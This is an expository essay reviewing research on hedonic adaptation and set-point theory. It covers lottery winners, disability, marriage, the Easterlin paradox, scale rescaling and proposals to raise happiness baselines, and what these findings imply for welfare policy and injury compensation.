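Lotteries are a cleaner test than marriage or illness because chance decides who wins. The prizes in the small 1978 study were mostly modest, according to Replication Index. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. People who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players who had not, and the gain lasted more than a decade with no sign of fading. This is strong evidence against complete adaptation, since neither personality nor ageing can explain a difference produced by chance.

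According to Replication Index, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) studied very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive a prefabricated house to replace a shack of cardboard and tin. The families who received a house became more satisfied with their housing and stayed more satisfied. They also became more satisfied with their quality of life at first, but that gain disappeared within about 28 months. In the German panel, people who moved home were also more satisfied with their housing for years, but their overall life satisfaction barely changed.

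Replication Index suggests that people don't think about their housing when they rate their whole life. If so, the families may still have been benefiting from their new houses after two years, even though their overall ratings no longer reflected it.

### Life satisfaction and feelings

Nearly all of these panel results are about life satisfaction, while the original treadmill theory was about feelings. Feelings can improve quickly. In a 1982 study by Silver, people with spinal cord injuries had more negative than positive emotions one week after the accident, but by the eighth week the positive ones were stronger. Silver had no measurements from before the injuries, so the study can't show whether people recovered fully.

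In a meta-analysis of longitudinal studies, Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012) found that most events affected life satisfaction more strongly and consistently than feelings. *Predicting wellbeing over one year using sociodemographic factors, personality, health behaviours, cognition* cites meta-analytic evidence that having children or becoming unemployed can have lasting effects. The Swedish lottery winners gained much more in life satisfaction than in happiness or mental health. Someone can know that their life has improved and still feel about the same from day to day. The treadmill theory therefore fits the evidence on feelings better than the evidence on life satisfaction, though researchers have followed feelings through major events much less often.

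### The 2006 revision

Diener and colleagues used the early panel results to propose five changes to the treadmill theory:

1. **People's set points are not neutral.** About three quarters of the samples in one review had more pleasant than unpleasant feelings, and 80% of people in the World Values Survey said they were very or quite happy.
2. **Set points differ between people.** Besides the evidence on heritability and stability, personality predicts well-being better than any single demographic fact, such as age or income.
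3. **One person can have several set points.** Pleasant and unpleasant feelings both decline with age at some stages of life, so one part of well-being gets worse while another gets better. In the Australian panel, changes in satisfaction with work and with marriage correlated only .48.
4. **Set points can change.** Besides the studies of life events, Diener and colleagues cite large and lasting differences between countries. Nine national characteristics, including income and life expectancy, accounted for 85% of the differences in average well-being.
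5. **People adapt differently to the same event.** Their main evidence is the spread in the marriage study, which is weaker evidence than it looks without a comparison group.

Diener and colleagues kept the idea that people have their own usual levels of happiness, partly because of inherited temperament, and that they often adapt. They rejected the claim that adaptation is inevitable, and doubted that it is as automatic as getting used to a smell. One alternative they discuss, from Kahneman and Thaler, is that a circumstance keeps affecting people for as long as it draws their attention. This fits the experiment with houses. Diener and colleagues objected that it could not explain why people who had lost a job remained less satisfied after finding a new one, but the objection is weaker if unemployment has little or no lasting effect on satisfaction after people return to work.

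### Headey's case for replacing the theory

By 2007 Headey was calling for a major revision of his own dynamic equilibrium theory to account for long-term change. In *A Theory of Life Satisfaction Dynamics*, Headey and Muffels go further and propose a different theory. They object that set-point theory explains only stability, while substantial minorities in panel surveys from several Western countries have had large, long-term changes in satisfaction. They want one theory to explain why some people's satisfaction stays the same over 25 years, while other people's changes or goes up and down.

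I think Headey and Muffels are right about the main problem with the revised theory, which is that neither recovery nor lasting change counts against it unless it can predict which will happen. Under the theory, a widow who recovers has returned to her set point, and one who doesn't has acquired a new one. But any replacement would still have to explain why people on average return to their old level of happiness after marrying and come close to it after losing a spouse.

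*Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* suggests that people tend to recover from events they had no part in causing, but that events that depend partly on their own behaviour, such as divorce or job loss, may shift their baseline. Low satisfaction can also make such events more likely, so a bad period may prolong itself. Widowhood fits this pattern, but disability does not, because people rarely cause it but recover very little. Whether the new circumstances last does not reliably predict recovery either, since widows and widowers who never remarried still regained most of their lost satisfaction.

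## What the theory is used to argue about welfare and the future

### Whether trying to raise happiness is futile

Set-point theory seems to imply that nobody can make people lastingly happier. The argument goes like this:

1. Each person has a level of happiness fixed by their genes and personality.
2. People return to that level whatever happens to them.
3. Personal effort and public policy can only change what happens to people.
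4. Therefore, neither can make anyone lastingly happier.

If set-point theory were right, economic and social policy would be futile as a way to make people happier, and individuals could do little for themselves except, perhaps, consult a psychologist. Brickman and Campbell drew roughly this conclusion from the treadmill. Easterlin (2003) spells it out in *Explaining happiness* in order to reject it.

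The panel studies contradict the claim that people always return to their baseline, most clearly for disability. Diener and colleagues also cite the large differences in happiness between nations as evidence against it. A nation's level of wealth strongly predicts its average well-being, while changes in wealth have inconsistent effects. If people adapted fully to their conditions, only recent changes in wealth would affect a country's happiness, and a country that had long been rich would be no happier than one that had long been poor.

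Some of these national differences may come from how people use the scales. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (Fabian, 2021) cites a study of ten European countries that corrected for this by having people rate the same imaginary lives. Denmark fell from first place to fifth after the correction. Corrections of this size can reorder countries with similar scores, but they are less likely to explain the gap between rich countries and very poor ones.

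Diener and colleagues also cite experiments in which people made themselves happier. In one, people became happier after doing several kind acts on one day each week. Several exercises that Seligman and others tested online had effects lasting at least six months, and Fordyce's broader programme had effects lasting a year or more. But a six-month follow-up can't rule out adaptation. In the German panel, people who married were still more satisfied in the year after the wedding than they had been before, and the average gain disappeared only later.

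Even if people always returned to their baseline, policy could still improve welfare, because temporary happiness counts. A gain of 10 points that halves each period adds up to 20 points in total, and one that shrinks by a tenth each period adds up to 100.

Some versions of set-point theory also allow that policies to relieve hardship can raise happiness. *Greater Happiness for a Greater Number* describes Cummins's view that people maintain their happiness at around 7.5 out of 10, much as the body maintains its temperature. Bad enough conditions can overwhelm this process, so removing them would make people happier, but further improvements would not.

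### Economic growth and the Easterlin paradox

Richer people are usually happier than poorer people at any given time, and richer countries are happier than poorer ones. Yet Easterlin reported in 1974 that happiness in the United States had not risen appreciably since the Second World War, despite large increases in income. This is the Easterlin paradox. If people adapt to higher incomes and judge their own income against other people's, growth that raises everyone's income won't make them happier for long.

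Adaptation can't explain the whole paradox. If people fully adapted to their own incomes, those who had been rich for decades would be no happier than those who had been poor for decades. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* therefore treats social comparison as a necessary part of the explanation.

In *Happiness Adaptation to Income beyond "Basic Needs"* (2008), Di Tella and MacCulloch tested for adaptation by relating people's happiness to their income in the current year and in each of the previous seven years. Suppose that a given amount of extra income this year adds 0.3 points to happiness, and that the same extra income in each of the previous three years subtracts 0.1 points. A permanent pay rise of that amount then adds 0.3 points in the first year, 0.2 in the second, 0.1 in the third and nothing after that. Adaptation is complete if the effects of current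 and past income sum to zero.

Among 4,987 West Germans, homeowners adapted fully after around seven years, while tenants did not. Di Tella and MacCulloch found a similar split between the richer and poorer halves of a group of European countries, although adaptation in the richer half could take more than five years. These findings fit the idea that money matters until people have met their basic needs. But home ownership is a rough measure of wealth, and many German tenants could already meet their basic needs. Proto and Rustichini (2013), in *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction*, also found that life satisfaction rises clearly with national income up to about $15,000 per person and then flattens.

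People may adapt less to status than to income. Graham and Oswald (2006), in *Hedonic Capital*, describe another analysis of the German panel, which could not reject full adaptation to income after four years. A one-standard-deviation rise in status was worth about as much happiness as half a standard deviation of income in the short run, and more than three standard deviations in the long run. This weakens the case for economic growth as a route to happiness, since not everyone can rise in status at once.

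The treadmill theory also predicts that fast-growing countries should be happier than slow-growing ones with the same income. If circumstances improve by a constant amount g each period, the adaptation level never catches up, and the gap between the two settles at g/a, where a is the speed of adaptation. With g at 2 and a at 0.5, people stay 4 points above neutral for as long as growth continues, so happiness would be flat over time, as in the paradox. But according to Di Tella and MacCulloch, Deaton found in 2008 that among countries with the same income, those that had recently grown faster were less happy. Simple adaptation therefore seems to be the wrong explanation for differences between countries, even if it fits some of the data on individuals.

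Economists still disagree about whether the Easterlin paradox exists. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, list many developed countries with flat happiness trends, but exclude China and Central and Eastern Europe. Stevenson and Wolfers dispute the paradox, while Easterlin and O'Connor reply that such critics use periods too short to separate long-term growth from booms and recessions. Blanchflower and Bryson (2024), in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?*, report that life satisfaction has risen over the last decade, but so have negative feelings in Europe and despair in the United States. Whether people have become happier may therefore depend on which part of well-being we measure.

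### What Easterlin recommends

Easterlin accepts complete adaptation to income but rejects set-point theory for health and family life. He attributes the difference to how people's aspirations change. Someone whose aspirations rise as fast as their income gets no closer to having what they want, but someone who marries happily and keeps the same aspirations does get closer.

His evidence comes from American surveys in 1978 and 1994 that asked people which things were part of the good life and which they already had. Between their twenties and their thirties or early forties, people went from owning 1.7 of ten expensive goods, such as a car or a swimming pool, to owning 3.1. The number they wanted rose from 4.4 to 5.6, so they were hardly any closer to having everything they wanted. By contrast, many older people without a spouse had not adjusted their wishes to their situation. Among people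 aged 45 or over, 43% of those who had never married and 62% of those who were widowed still wanted a happy marriage.

This comparison is less informative than it looks. People could add a swimming pool to their list after buying a car, but could name a happy marriage only once. If married people came to expect more from their marriages, the survey would have missed it.

Easterlin also followed Americans born between 1953 and 1972 through their twenties. On a happiness scale from 1 to 3, those who married averaged 2.2 to 2.3, while those still unmarried stayed at about 2.1. He argues that happier people can't have been more likely to marry, because the average among those left unmarried would then have fallen. But that average could have stayed level if happier people married while everyone else became slightly happier with age. The German panel measured people before they married, and their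 satisfaction showed no lasting gain on average.

The case is stronger for health. Among Americans born in the 1950s, average happiness was 2.36 for those in excellent health and 1.63 for those in poor health. Unhappiness can make people rate their health worse, but the panel studies of disability also suggest that poor health lowers happiness.

Easterlin concludes that people spend too much time earning money and too little on their families and health. They expect a higher income to make them happier because they don't foresee that their aspirations will rise too. They don't learn from experience either, because they judge their past by their present aspirations and wrongly remember having been less happy.

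This is reasonable advice for a well-paid person deciding whether to work longer hours, but weaker for someone who is poor. Even for richer people, the Swedish lottery study found that large prizes raised life satisfaction for over a decade. And the evidence on marriage and health doesn't show how much happiness another hour with one's family would bring.

### Compensation for disability

Adaptation might also seem to justify smaller court awards for injuries. If compensation should match the happiness a person loses, and injured people regain some of that happiness over time, then a court that assumes the initial loss is permanent will award too much. By the same reasoning, governments should give less priority to preventing disabilities.

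The size of any reduction in the award depends on how far people adapt. Someone who loses 2 points of life satisfaction in the first year and 1 point in each of the next 19 years loses 21 points in total, compared with 40 without adaptation. That would justify a much smaller but still substantial award. According to Prati and Senik, the economists Oswald and Powdthavee reported in 2008 that people partly adapt to disability, but rejected the popular idea that severely injured people recover quickly and completely. In the panel results that Diener and colleagues describe, people hardly recovered, which would justify almost no reduction.

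Easterlin cites a comparison of 675 disabled Americans with over 1,000 non-disabled Americans. The disabled group was less satisfied on average, and people with more severe or multiple conditions were less satisfied still. He adds that hearing aids, medication, wheelchairs and help from friends make adjustment easier. Some of these cost money, so a court that cut an injured person's award because people usually adapt might leave that person unable to pay for things that help them adapt.

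Even someone who returns to their old level of happiness may have lost something, depending on what counts as welfare. Graham and Oswald describe a study by Riis and others in which dialysis patients reported their mood repeatedly and were no less happy than healthy people. If only feelings matter for welfare, the illness may have done these patients little harm apart from their initial distress and any years of life lost. If it also matters what people can do, or whether they get what they want, the illness may have harmed them a great deal.

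Fabian gives the example of a man having chemotherapy who was asked how limited he was in his hobbies. He first answered "quite a bit", because he found gardening difficult. Four weeks later he could no longer garden at all, but he answered "a little", because he was now reading instead. He may have found that he enjoyed reading just as much, but he had chosen gardening when he could do either, and he no longer had that choice. His second answer is an encouraging sign of how he was coping, but a poor measure of what he had lost to the illness.

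### When people change how they use the scale

The man with cancer may also have changed what he meant by "a little". Fabian calls this change in the meaning of people's answers "scale norming", and Prati and Senik call it "rescaling". It can happen whether or not people's feelings change, whereas adaptation is a change in the feelings themselves.

Prati and Senik describe rescaling with a formula:

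reported satisfaction = (actual satisfaction − k) / d

Here k is how far the scale has shifted upwards and d is how much it has stretched. Someone whose actual satisfaction stays at 8 reports 8 when k is 0 and d is 1. If the worst and best lives they can imagine both improve by 2 points, k is 2 and they report 6. If only the best life improves, so that d is 1.1, they report about 7.3.

Fabian illustrates the problem with a study of Tongans who applied to move to New Zealand through a visa lottery. Those who won and moved had higher incomes than those who lost, but placed themselves no higher on a ladder from poor to rich. Yet the migrants put themselves 0.75 steps above where they remembered being in Tonga. They may have started comparing themselves with richer people, so the same step stood for a better life than before.

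To estimate rescaling, Prati and Senik used American surveys from 1959 to 2008 that asked people to rate their current lives and their lives five years earlier. The average rating of current life was 6.58 in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964, an apparent gain of 0.23 points. But in 1964, people rated their lives in 1959 at only 5.92. If they remembered correctly and used the same scale for both answers, the gain was 0.89 points.

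Prati and Senik lowered such gains slightly to correct for faulty memory, then added them up over half a century. Satisfaction roughly doubled if the scale only shifted, and rose to about two and a half times its original level if the scale only stretched. Income per person almost tripled over the same period. On either assumption, the Easterlin paradox disappears. The method also suggests that the Russian invasion made Ukrainians less satisfied, although the average satisfaction they reported was about the same in 2023 as in 2018.

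These results depend heavily on memory. In an earlier paper, *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (2020), Prati and Senik treated the same tendency to rate the past lower as biased recall. To measure this bias, they later asked Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks afterwards, to recall how they had felt. People remembered being 0.12 points less satisfied than they had reported. The 2026 analysis assumes that the bias is the same over five years.

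But people may believe their lives have improved over five years, while few would expect much improvement in two weeks. In an experiment by Ross that Fabian describes, students took a study-skills course that had no effect. Those who rated their skills at 6 out of 10 both before and after the course remembered starting at 4. A similar belief in progress could make Americans underrate their past. The published averages imply that, if the scale only shifted, a bias of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points in each five-year comparison would erase the entire rise. Prati and Senik tested biases of up to 0.6 points and still found a clear increase.

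Prati and Senik also report that life events explain 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in happiness after their correction. This would be good evidence for rescaling if those events didn't affect people's memories. But someone who has just divorced may assume that they were happier when married, which would strengthen the link between events and the corrected scores even without rescaling. Prati and Senik say that no study has definitively separated rescaling from the hedonic treadmill. Their estimates are best read as showing how much happier Americans would be if rescaling explained the difference.

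Fabian tried to reduce the problem of memory by asking 278 students and 1,050 other Australians to draw a graph of their life satisfaction over the past ten years, and to rate it now and ten years ago. He argued that faulty recall could not explain differences between the graph and the ratings, because both relied on the same memories. For 13.6% of people, the two differed in a way that fits a changing scale. But more than half of these people had graphs and ratings that moved in opposite directions, and some may have answered carelessly. Excluding everyone whose answers moved in opposite directions lowers the figure to 6.2%.

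In *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, Charlie Harrison tested for rescaling, the possibility that people have become happier but rate their happiness more strictly. Unhappy people are more likely to leave a job or a partner. If rescaling has happened, someone who reports a 4 today is happier than someone who gave the same score decades ago, so low scores should be less closely linked to leaving. Harrison found that the link had stayed about the same or become slightly stronger.

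This is some evidence that the scale has not shifted, but a stretched scale could produce the same result. If each point now covers twice as much actual happiness, a one-point difference could predict leaving more strongly than before. Harrison accepts that the evidence against a shift is weak and doesn't rule out stretching. Prati and Senik find the larger gains when they assume the scale has stretched.

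Rescaling therefore weakens both set-point theory and some of the evidence against it, because scores may return to their old level, or change permanently, without happiness doing the same. Rescaling can also distort comparisons of which policies or charities do the most good. If people who receive money start giving lower scores to the same level of happiness, and people who receive therapy do not, comparing their scores will understate the benefit of the money.

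### Raising the baseline itself

If better circumstances do little for happiness in the long run, we could try to raise people's baselines instead. The philosopher David Pearce argues for doing this biologically. An argument of this kind based on set-point theory has three premises:

1. In the long run, people are about as happy as their baseline, whatever their circumstances.
2. Baselines depend largely on biology, which we could learn to change.
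3. It would be good for future people to be happier.

It concludes that changing human biology is the most promising way to make future people happier.

The evidence on disability and lottery prizes shows that circumstances matter more than set-point theory implies, which weakens the case for making biology the priority. But if some people are persistently happier than others in similar circumstances, giving everyone a baseline like theirs could still do a lot of good, even if better housing and health care also help.

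The practical difficulty is greater. The genetic variants linked to well-being have tiny effects, and changing a few of them might do little if Lykken and Tellegen are right that whole combinations of genes matter. Prati and Senik cite evidence that the brain reduces its dopamine receptors to prevent overstimulation, so the effect of a drug that merely added pleasure might wear off, like that of any other improvement in circumstances.

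Biology may not be the only way to raise a baseline. Graham and Oswald propose that people draw on a stock of "hedonic capital", such as friendships, health and self-esteem. They can use what it produces to feel good now or to maintain the stock. In the simplest version of their model, with no shocks and returns that grow with the square root of the stock, well-being settles at:

baseline = z² / (4δ)

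Here z is how efficiently a person turns the stock into well-being, and δ is the share of the stock that wears away each period. Raising z by 20% raises the baseline by 44%, and halving δ doubles it. Graham and Oswald treat z as part of a person's psychological make-up, but better health care or more stable friendships might reduce δ. They don't estimate either quantity, so we can't tell from the model which would be easier to change.

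Making people permanently happier would not necessarily stop them from responding to good and bad events, although this is a common worry. If a treatment added the same amount to every feeling, people would still feel better after a success than after a failure, and would still have a reason to improve their lives. But a treatment that dulled all their reactions might lead them to put up with conditions they ought to change.

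It would also be hard to tell whether the treatment had worked. Fabian imagines an introvert and an extravert who are equally satisfied with their lives, although the extravert gives higher ratings. Turning every introvert into an extravert would then raise average ratings without making anyone more satisfied. A biological treatment could have the same effect, so higher ratings alone would not show that people had become happier.
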